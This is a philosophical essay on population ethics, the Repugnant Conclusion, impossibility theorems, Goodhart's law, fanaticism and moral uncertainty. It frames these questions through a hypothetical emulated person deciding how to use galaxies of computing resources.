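A+ contains the ten billion people in A, just as well off, plus another ten billion whose lives are worth living. The second group lives so far away that the two never meet, and nobody has taken anything from them, so it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. B has higher total and average well-being than A+, and perfect equality, so it seems better than A+. If both judgments are right, B can't be worse than A.

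The same reasoning applies to B. We can add 20 billion people at a welfare of 6, then compare the result with 40 billion people at 36. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare to 60 per cent of its previous level, so after n rounds there are 10 × 2ⁿ billion people at 100 × 0.6ⁿ. After nine rounds there are about 5 trillion people at a welfare of about 1.

Parfit called the end point the Repugnant Conclusion. It is the claim that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*). The steps above show only that the larger population is no worse, but most people think it is far worse.

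Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists four claims that can't all be true. Adding people with good lives does not make things worse if no one else is affected. Between populations of the same size, one with higher average welfare and more equality is better. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. Finally, ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living.

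One round of the argument is enough if the numbers are large. This matters because someone might object that A and A+ are too different to rank, in which case "no worse than" would mean very little and nine such steps in a row might prove nothing. Suppose we add a trillion people at 1 to A, which makes the total 2 trillion. A second population of 1.01 trillion people, all at 2, has a higher total (2.02 trillion), a higher average and perfect equality. If A were better than this second population, it would also have to be better than A with the extra trillion people, which Rocché's first claim rules out.

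The problem remains even if people have a right to keep the welfare they have. Turning A+ into B would take 40 units from each of ten billion people, but an emulated person could instead create B from scratch on empty computers, and nobody would lose anything.

If she took the steps in order, she might add the extra minds because doing so harms nobody, equalize everyone's welfare because that is fairer, and then judge the outcome worse than where she began. People with circular preferences about holidays or cars can return to their first choice and lose only time or money, but she would have to end ten billion lives to get from B back to A.

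### What each way out costs

Ranking populations by average welfare is one way to stop the argument, because it makes A+ worse than A. But if ten people are in agony, adding an eleventh in slightly less agony raises the average, so this view counts the addition as an improvement.

Another is to say that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 20. Each extra person in A+ then counts as 10 − 20 = −10, and A+ is worse than A. But a hundred new people at 10 would count as −1,000, while one new person tortured at −100 would count as −120. On this view, someone who had to choose between creating the hundred people and creating the torture victim should create the torture victim. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

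The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists other proposals, such as discounting the welfare of future people, giving up transitivity, and appealing to equality or desert. According to the entry, such theories often avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have other counterintuitive results.

In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that this is no accident. One of his theorems shows that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet all of these conditions:

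1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. There is some number of excellent lives that makes up for one life slightly worse than nothing. Adding them all is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
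4. A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
5. When nobody else is affected, adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives.
6. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

Many people would give up the claim that adding good lives never makes things worse in order to escape Parfit's argument. That claim is not on this list, so they would still have to reject one of the six conditions. Anyone who rejects the third must hold that no number of wonderful lives could make up for a single life with slightly more discomfort than comfort.

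Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, say such theorems appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. An anti-realist need not call any of these beliefs false, but she still can't act on all six conditions. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem either. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that the problem arises for any theory on which welfare matters when everything else is equal.

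### What people choose

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put questions of this kind to 5,776 people in nine online experiments. One experiment closely matched Parfit's first step. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at +10, who would live too far away ever to meet them. They answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilisation is much better) to 7 (the larger one is much better), with 4 for equally good. The average was 2.71 among participants told to follow their gut feeling and 3.39 among those told to think hard. Both groups had accepted that a life at +10 is worth living, but both leaned towards the smaller civilisation.

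Other participants compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the larger population, which has slightly higher average welfare but nearly twice as much total suffering.

When participants then answered the question in general terms, most favoured the total instead. They said that it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than average, and bad for unhappy people to do so even if they are less unhappy than average. Within a few minutes, and without anyone leading them through an argument, 27 per cent of participants in the happy version and 35 per cent in the unhappy version contradicted themselves by favouring the total in the general question and the average in the particular cases.

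In another experiment, participants preferred 100,000 people at welfare level 90 to 1,000 people at 100. They were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at 70. At 50 they preferred the smaller one, even when the larger one had a billion people. If they always gave up a tenth of everyone's welfare for a hundredfold increase in numbers, as they did in the first choice, seven such trades would bring them below the level of 50 that they had rejected. Nobody asked participants about the trades in between, or about lives at +1, so the experiment did not test the Repugnant Conclusion itself. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably reject it.

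When everyone was equally happy, participants also preferred a population of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. They had been told there would be several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding, but some worried about crowding anyway. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

An emulated person would have to create a population as well as compare populations, and people seem to answer differently when they imagine creating one. Participants required about three happy people for each unhappy one when they judged whether a world of extreme happiness and extreme suffering was better than no world. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted a higher ratio before they would press a button to create such a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing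 worst-case outcomes* puts the average at about 100 to one. The centre campaigns on this issue, and the wording of the question may explain part of the gap. But if the difference is real, an emulated person might refuse to create a world that she would be glad to find already there.

These experiments are among the first of their kind, and almost all the participants were Americans recruited online. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein calls the paper "a strong start" that needs follow-up work. Participants also said that adding a happy person is about as good as adding an unhappy one is bad. In the same evaluation, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this finding, because he expects the answer to depend on which other populations people could choose.

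### Whether the repugnance is a mistake

People might resolve the conflict by distrusting one of the judgments that cause it, and philosophers have mostly questioned the judgment that the vast population is worse. In a 2008 paper, *In Defence of Repugnance*, Michael Huemer argued that this intuition comes from several errors, which Zuber and colleagues summarise. People can't intuitively grasp very large numbers, and they are bad at adding up many small amounts. They imagine themselves in each population and prefer the one where they would live well. They also hear "barely worth living" as describing a bad life, when by definition it is a good one.

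There is evidence that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers. In a 1992 study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds when each person considered only one of those numbers. Someone who pictures one struggling bird in each case feels no more strongly about 200,000 birds than about 2,000. Huemer's last point has some support too. In one of the population experiments, 96 of 622 recruits thought that level 0 meant extreme unhappiness, although the instructions had just defined it as neutral.

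However, Caviola and colleagues left those 96 people out of their main analysis, and the rest still preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50. Insensitivity to numbers also doesn't explain the whole pattern. If one billion and ten billion happy people had seemed the same to participants, they should have been indifferent, but they preferred one billion. When the people were unhappy, participants' preference for the smaller population became stronger as the numbers grew.

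Theron Pummer replied to this kind of debunking in a 2013 paper, *Intuitions about Large Number Cases*. He considered whether enough mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. Most people think not, and Pummer argued that this answer has decent intuitive support that does not depend on imagining a huge number. This may be right, because someone who thinks mild pains and torture differ in kind has a reason to say no without picturing all the hangnails, just as one can know that no even number is odd without picturing every even number.

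The debate over Huemer's argument is unresolved, but a small case helps separate the issues. A comment under *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* claims that the principles behind the Repugnant Conclusion are repugnant even with two people, since they would permit killing someone and replacing them with someone else. Someone could literally do this with emulated people, by deleting a contented mind and starting a slightly happier one on the same computer. Most people would recoil, even though only two minds are involved. But this case involves killing, which Parfit's comparison doesn't, so the horror may have a different source.

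If the theorems are right, any theory of population ethics will have some implication that looks terrible, so it makes little sense to reject a theory merely because it has one. The 29 philosophers and economists who signed the statement by Zuber and colleagues drew roughly this lesson. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they disagree about why that implication shouldn't rule a theory out. They take no position on the conclusion itself. They also report that in 2017 Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because one can't reject a strong argument merely by saying that its conclusion is implausible.

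But their reasoning applies equally well to the other conditions. Someone who would rather accept the Sadistic Conclusion could say that it is only one implausible result among many. The statement gives an emulated person good reason not to automatically reject every principle that implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't give her a method for choosing which principle to give up.

Some people think the puzzle depends on numbers that don't exist. Several of the signatories doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before one chooses a theory. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues more bluntly that utility is a device for comparing ways to share resources, not a quantity in people's heads that can be added up. Emulating a brain would not settle this, because an engineer could read the state of every simulated neuron and still have no rule for turning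 those states into a welfare score.

### Minds made to a budget

Zuber and colleagues mention another reason not to worry: the vast population may never be possible, in which case theories that disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion might still agree about every real decision. That is reasonable for a species confined to one planet, and at first even emulated people would cost far too much to run by the trillion. But new kinds of mind could be much simpler than a human brain, and an emulated person with the resources of a galaxy would have far more computing power than Earth could supply.

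She might have to choose between quality and quantity long before that. Suppose she has 1,000 units of computing power. A mind with friends, projects and a detailed virtual world uses 10 units and has a welfare of 100. A stripped-down mind that is mildly pleased all day uses 0.01 units and has a welfare of 1. She can run 100 of the first kind, for a total of 10,000, or 100,000 of the second, for a total of 100,000. If she goes by total welfare, she should fill her computers with the simple minds. The answer would change if engineers got the cost of the richer mind below 1 unit, since the richer minds would then give the higher total as well as the higher average. So whether she faces this conflict depends partly on engineering, and a budget could lead her towards the Repugnant Conclusion without her ever having considered it as a moral question. (These totals assume that each running mind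 counts as one person, which copies make doubtful.)

Software could also produce a few minds that gain far more from resources than anyone else. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much more from everything than people do that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that people might build such beings. A digital mind could run faster than a brain and so fit more experience into each hour, cost less to keep alive, or have a capacity for pleasure that no animal has. Many minds with ordinary human interests could together have the same effect.

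Suppose 1,001 hours of computer time must be divided between a human, who gains 1 unit of welfare from each hour, and a digital mind, which gains 1,000 from each hour no matter how many it has already had. Maximizing total welfare means giving the digital mind every hour. Making the two equally well off means giving the human 1,000 hours and the digital mind one. If fairness means equal shares, each gets 500.5 hours. These principles conflict less in ordinary life, because people have similar needs and a hungry person usually gains more from a meal than someone who has just eaten.

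Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the claims of new minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that a naive attempt to honour them could be a disaster for humanity. They recommend planning in advance which kinds of mind to create.

### Accepting the demotion of humanity or rejecting the principles

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that widely held principles already threaten the priority we give human interests. One is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human being's capacity, together they have as much as 10¹³ human beings, over a thousand times the present population, and by this principle their interests would vastly outweigh ours.

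People who reject this way of counting often say that reasoning or moral agency gives humans a higher status. But artificial minds might come to reason as well as humans, or much better. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to suppose there is one threshold of moral status, that humans are just above it, and that no being could ever cross a higher one. If it is acceptable to sacrifice an ant colony to save a person, it is hard to say why people should not make sacrifices for beings that surpass them by as much.

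Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss three recent books, and their main example is Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025). Sebo treats several claims as having a real chance of being true, including that insects and AI systems matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, and that their welfare adds up. Together with a principle of equal consideration for equal interests, these claims seem to imply that one should let a runaway trolley hit a human stranger rather than two ants. They also wonder whether Sebo's view would allow people to serve as janitors on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. Sebo's practical advice is much milder, and they doubt that his principles justify this mildness.

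They also note that several claims can each have a real chance of being true even when there is no real chance that all of them are. If Sebo's four claims were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 10,000. This is a strong reply unless one multiplies that small chance by an enormous number of beings, and that way of reasoning has serious problems of its own.

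The argument has the form "if these principles are true, humanity deserves a radical demotion". Someone can accept the principles and the demotion, or find the demotion absurd and conclude that a principle is false. In their 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong did not choose between these responses. In the published version, they say they disagree. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles.

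Both responses are logically consistent, so the choice between them depends on whether the principles or the horror at their result is more trustworthy. The horror is suspect because the people who feel it are the ones who would be demoted. Huemer similarly suspects that people judge populations by imagining their own place in them. But the principles are also untested here, because they gained their appeal from cases about human beings in which replacing everybody was never at issue.

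Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine an impartial alien visitor weighing the interests of every creature on Earth. An emulated person would be a poor substitute because, although she remembers being human and may love people who still are, a rule that favours software minds would benefit her and every copy she made.

She could avoid some of these conflicts by never creating the minds whose claims would outweigh everyone else's. Beings who never exist have no complaint about being denied computer time. But her principles already disagree about whether adding good lives makes the world better. If it does, as the total view holds, leaving her computers empty would be an enormous loss.

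## Why values that agree in daily life separate over cosmic resources

Two neighbours can hold opposite views for decades on whether adding good lives makes the world better without noticing that they disagree. Both look after their children, give to famine relief and would pull a stranger's baby out of a pond, and neither can create a population of billions. An emulated person with the resources of many galaxies could create one, and almost everything she did would depend on whether she thought adding good lives makes the world better.

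### Finland and Costa Rica

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives seem. Everyone would still call a healthy millionaire with a loving family happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But "happy" covers several things that usually go together, and a child who learns the word from examples like these can't tell which of those things it refers to. Two such children may grow up and compare a Finn who rates her life highly but seldom feels elated with a Costa Rican who often feels elated but rates her life lower. They may well disagree about which woman is happier, even though they have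 agreed about nearly everyone else they ever discussed.

Alexander thinks people learn "good" in the same way. Every moral outlook condemns stealing from the poor and approves of charity, and an outlook seems plausible largely because it fits such cases. But if people followed their outlooks to the extreme, utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious believers might spend eternity singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations doesn't need to know which line she is on. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

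A single person's values can split in the same way. Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all the lines at once, so past the junction every destination repels him. One commenter objected that without a definite moral system he should feel indifferent to these destinations, so something must be producing the disgust. Another replied that an instinctive reaction is not yet a moral judgment. People discard some of their reactions when they reflect, and someone can recoil from both outcomes without having a considered ranking of them. The reply seems right, though the disgust still gives an emulated person a reason to avoid both outcomes. That reason doesn't help her decide what to do with the galaxies instead.

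Moral realists have this problem too, although Alexander says that it affects only people who think morality depends on human attitudes, and that everyone else can just do what is actually ethical. A realist still has to find out which moral theory is true, and much of her evidence consists of judgments about everyday cases, where the rival theories agree.

### How far correlated measures diverge

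Alexander took his idea from *Why the tails come apart* (2015), which explains why the best basketball players are not the tallest men and the richest people are not the cleverest. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Ten people are four standard deviations (roughly, four times the typical distance from the average) above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will probably be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less clever group, even though extra intelligence never reduces wealth.

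The same thing happens if two moral outlooks each give every possible future a score. Suppose both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. For two futures picked at random, the probability that both outlooks rank them the same way is

P(same ranking) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With a correlation of 0.9, this is about 86 per cent. Now suppose someone chooses the best of *n* futures by the first outlook. If *m*(*n*) is the expected highest score among *n* random draws, her choice scores *m*(*n*) by the first outlook but on average only ρ × *m*(*n*) by the second. The best future by the second outlook would have scored *m*(*n*), so by that outlook she loses

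(1 − ρ) × *m*(*n*).

The expected highest score is about 2.5 with 100 futures and 4.9 with a million, so she suffers a modest loss of about 0.25 standard deviations in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Even with a million futures, her choice would be about 4.4 standard deviations above average by the outlook she ignored, which is better than all but a handful of them. *Why the tails come apart* makes a similarly reassuring point about choosing a charity, which is that the one that looks best is probably not the very best but is still the best bet.

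If moral outlooks diverged only as much as arm strength and grip strength do, an emulated person could follow any of them and the supporters of the others would have little to complain about. Alexander doubts that the divergence is so mild. The man with the strongest arm usually has a good grip as well, but a religious believer would regard a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not a close second. Comparing moral outlooks to normally distributed traits therefore understates how far they diverge.

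### When the best-looking option is a mistake

Machine-learning researchers know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several ways this can happen. A coach who picks players by height alone runs into "regressional" Goodhart, because height is only loosely related to skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to overcome, since the coach can make a statistical allowance for it. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when someone pursues a measure so hard that she leaves the range in which it was related to her goal. This is Alexander's railway junction, and it is harder to anticipate because the measure stays related to the goal until she gets there.

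How much harm a measure does depends on how often it is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write it as

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is an option's true value, *M* is its measured value and ξ is the error. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, choosing options with higher and higher measured values continues to pay, though with diminishing returns. The trouble starts when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains. So if the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, an option with a spectacular score probably owes it to a spectacular error.

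El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where true values lie between fixed limits and errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options rises at first, then falls until it is no better than that of a random choice. Their rough rule is that selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from calculations that assume small errors, so it is less reliable at 0.9. It also doesn't hold if the true values have the heavier tail, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign.

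These results assume that the errors are independent of the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst options instead have the most extreme errors, pursuing the measure can do unlimited harm. Moral judgment might well be like this, because people have the least experience with the strangest options.

Suppose an emulated person can choose among a million plans for a galaxy. She judges all but 100 of them perfectly, and the true values of those she judges correctly run evenly from 0 to 10. The other 100, all of one strange kind, are worth −50 but seem to her to be worth 11. The correlation between her judgments and the true values is about 0.98, and she ranks 99.98 per cent of random pairs correctly. If she chooses among ten random plans, there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that they include a strange one, but if she picks the best of the whole million, she is certain to choose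 a plan worth −50. On Earth she chose among a few options at a time, mostly ones that other people had tried, so she could have had an excellent moral record without this flaw ever affecting her choices.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang produced a milder version of this in a simulation. An algorithm recommended content to a user who grew attached to whatever she had already seen. The measure of her satisfaction underestimated this attachment but still had a correlation of 0.8 with her real satisfaction. Out of 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the best would have given her a satisfaction score of 56,539. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave her 986. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and it is even weaker evidence about ethics, but it shows that choosing by a fairly good measure can lead to a terrible option.

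### Twenty billion galaxies

In the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. If people settled the local supercluster of galaxies and ran digital minds there, each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. With biological humans instead, at ten billion per star, the loss would be about 10¹⁴ per second. He concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years, while extinction would permanently prevent people from settling them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

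Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would reject that trade, because they would all be dead long before the first ship left. But today she and the utilitarian can campaign together against nuclear war.

A civilisation could also settle the galaxies and still waste them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. By their measure, a future is exactly half as valuable as the best if it is just as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. They argue that even this future could have a moral flaw that made it much less valuable,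 and they conclude that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great.

One reason is that people disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is good experiences. Other philosophers think it is getting what one wants, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. A doctor or a teacher doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because health and education help people according to all of them. But someone who designs minds has to choose. If she fills a galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends and understand nothing, a hedonist may think the outcome is nearly ideal, while someone who values friendship and knowledge may think it lacks almost everything that matters. If she fills it with artists, scholars and close families instead, the hedonist may think she has given up most of the good experiences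 the galaxy could have contained.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of 0.033, although its average score is 0.73. If the factors were added instead, a single flaw could lower the total by at most a fifth of its maximum. The model illustrates how one flaw could ruin a future, but it isn't evidence that the factors really multiply.

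A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren. The people in the common-sense utopia would be as happy as its description says, whatever else had been possible. These fractions also assume that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. If an emulated person's values leave some of these comparisons open, there may be no definite fraction to calculate.

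### Two functions that no past choice can tell apart

How good the common-sense utopia would be, compared with what is possible, depends mainly on whether value keeps growing with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear, so that twice the resources can do twice the good, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. If value levels off, the same society might be close to the maximum.

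Suppose *x* is the number of galaxies full of flourishing people. One person values an outcome at *x*, and another values it at *x*/(*x* + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Each prefers the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

| Option | Expected value by *x* | Expected value by *x*/(*x* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
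| 0.0004 of a galaxy for certain | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 50% chance of 0.001 of a galaxy | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| One galaxy for certain | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% chance of a billion galaxies | 10 million | 0.01 |

For resources smaller than a thousandth of a galaxy, the two functions differ by at most 0.1 per cent, so these people would disagree only about gambles that were almost tied. But given a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1 per cent chance of a billion galaxies, one of them thinks the gamble is ten million times better, and the other thinks the certain galaxy is fifty times better.

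A thousandth of the Milky Way is about a hundred million stars, and everything people have ever done has taken place around one star. An emulated person could remember every choice she had made and still not know which of the two functions described her values. Evolution and upbringing could not have favoured either function, because the two never led to different behaviour. She could ask herself the question about the galaxies and see what she felt, but her answer might depend on how the question was worded.

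A person's smaller choices are weak evidence of whether she thinks value levels off as the number of people grows. She may enjoy her tenth holiday in a year less than her first, but that concerns how much one person gains from more money, not how much additional people add to the world. People's insensitivity to large numbers looks like value levelling off, but if they care no more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, the levelling off happens far below the scale of a galaxy, and most of them would probably call it a mistake.

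Even if she somehow knew that value levels off, she would need to know where. The 1 in *x*/(*x* + 1) is arbitrary. If she replaced it with any number above about 99, she would prefer the 1 per cent chance of a billion galaxies, and she could not learn from any experience on Earth whether her own number was 1 or 100.

Her choice could also depend on whether aliens exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who thinks the value of the whole universe levels off has to count what is already there. If a trillion galaxies full of flourishing aliens exist somewhere out of reach, adding one more raises *x*/(*x* + 1) by about 10⁻²⁴, while a 1 per cent chance of adding a billion raises it by about 10⁻¹⁷ on average. The gamble is then ten million times better, just as it is for someone with linear values, because the curve is almost straight over such small changes.

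She could avoid this by counting only the difference her own civilisation makes, but then she has to decide how to count suffering. If good and bad things have separate limits, and one solar system of either gets halfway to its limit, then one solar system's worth of misery, scattered across 20 billion galaxies, would prevent the future from being mostly great. If she instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery and a million of joy cancel out, and adding a utopia around one star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second result strange and think it more natural to count good and bad separately, but then a tiny amount of misery rules out a near-best future. They conclude that few plausible views make such a future easy to achieve.

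### Tiny chances of vast value

Linear values also have strange implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Even if that utopia were as valuable as the best possible use of a whole galaxy, someone with linear values would think the gamble about 200,000 times better. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.

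Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though most people find it absurd. Suppose an emulated person is certain to receive one galaxy, and someone offers to double the amount if she lets her chance of receiving it fall by a tenth. A 90 per cent chance of two galaxies seems better than one for certain, so she agrees. She keeps getting the same offer, and each trade seems about as good as the last. After 34 trades, she has a 3 per cent chance of 17 billion galaxies and a 97 per cent chance of nothing. If there were no limit to the number of galaxies, she could keep trading until her chance of getting anything was as close to zero as you like.

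Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out this kind of problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) and show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be "reckless", like the choices of the person who takes all the trades. It may violate transitivity, so that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first. Or it may be "timid", so that a tiny extra risk is enough reason to pass up a gain of any size.

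Someone with the values *x*/(*x* + 1) is timid. She would accept the first two trades, have no preference about the third and refuse the fourth, which seems sensible. But suppose she were certain of a million galaxies and could have 20 billion instead, at a 1 in 100,000 risk of ending up with nothing. She would refuse 20,000 times as many galaxies because of a risk people accept all the time for much smaller rewards.

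Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. One of his objections is that the choices of people who reject it can depend on distant events they cannot affect, as with the aliens. Another is that if someone avoids fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities, say those below one in a million, a tiny change in the odds can turn an overwhelming reason into no reason at all.

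These are good arguments, but they rely on the judgment that each small trade is acceptable, and people formed that judgment in situations where the prizes were small and another chance usually came along. Fanaticism would also be dangerous in practice. Anyone who could convince a fanatical emulated person that she had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently enormous reward could get her to do almost anything. She would probably use up her resources on a series of long shots and gain nothing.

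### Whether anyone can follow a principle part of the way

Most people would like to count lives and weigh probabilities, but stop before the results become absurd. *The train to crazy town*, an essay about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, discusses whether this is possible. In one of its examples, from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises the expected total by 2 per cent, so someone who maximises expected value keeps pressing. After ten presses, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that anything is left.

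The essay's main argument comes from a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except total welfare, and we keep adding welfare to B. Either B eventually becomes better, which means enough welfare can outweigh rights, promises, friendship and everything else, or each extra unit of welfare counts for less and less, so that no amount is enough. Cowen's result covers any theory that gives some weight to welfare and can compare every pair of options. Anyone who wants to avoid both outcomes has to accept that some options can't be compared, so that at some point B stops being worse than A without becoming better or equally good.

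*The train to crazy town* favours this way out, and Cowen apparently does too. He told MacAskill in an interview that utilitarianism may be only a "mid-scale theory", one that works for tariffs and rent control but not for infinite worlds. MacAskill answered that people should be more ambitious in their moral reasoning. The essay borrows a reply from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that insisting on a line can be entirely principled even if there is no principled place to draw it.

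Rejecting an argument once it seems to have gone too far is probably good advice for human beings. Someone who decides this about an argument for giving away all her savings can return to a decent ordinary life, and she knows roughly what that involves from custom. But there is no customary way to use a galaxy. If an emulated person does nothing because she decides that her options can't be compared, the stars burn out unused, which Bostrom would count as an enormous loss. She also has to rely on her own sense of when an argument has become absurd, which is as untested at that scale as the principles it is supposed to restrain.

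She might prefer to divide her confidence between several theories and act on the average, but she must then put the theories on a common scale. Suppose she is unsure whether her values follow *x* or *x*/(*x* + 1). If she uses the formulas as they stand, they agree about small amounts, and even a one-in-a-million credence in linear value is enough to make her gamble a certain galaxy on a 1 per cent chance of a billion. If she rescales them so that both give a billion galaxies a value of 1, and thinks them equally likely, the certain galaxy has an average value of about 0.25 and the gamble 0.01. Her choice therefore depends on the scale, which neither theory determines.

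Moorhouse and MacAskill see a problem with scaling the theories so that they agree on the value of the best possible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight she gave to linear value to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices whose effects she already knew. It seems absurd that learning there is more at stake should make her give so much less weight to the view on which the stakes matter most. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give linear views more influence than bounded ones, though they call such comparisons "very thorny".

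A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a more cautious rule. An emulated person could collect all the value functions that fit her everyday judgments, scale them to agree about everyday cases, and choose the option whose lowest score from any of them is highest. In the example, the lowest score is 0.5 for the certain galaxy and 0.01 for the gamble, so she takes the galaxy. The rule prevents fanaticism, but it gives whichever function scores the options lowest a great deal of influence over the choice. Some people think that settling other star systems would be a catastrophe under any arrangement. If she included a function that reflected their view, the rule could prevent her from settling any.

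## Judging changes to one's own motives

An emulated person who is unsure whether the value of settling more galaxies levels off could end her doubt by editing her own mind. She could make herself firmly believe that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, or that one galaxy is nearly enough. She would be pleased with the result either way, because she would judge the edit by the belief it had given her.

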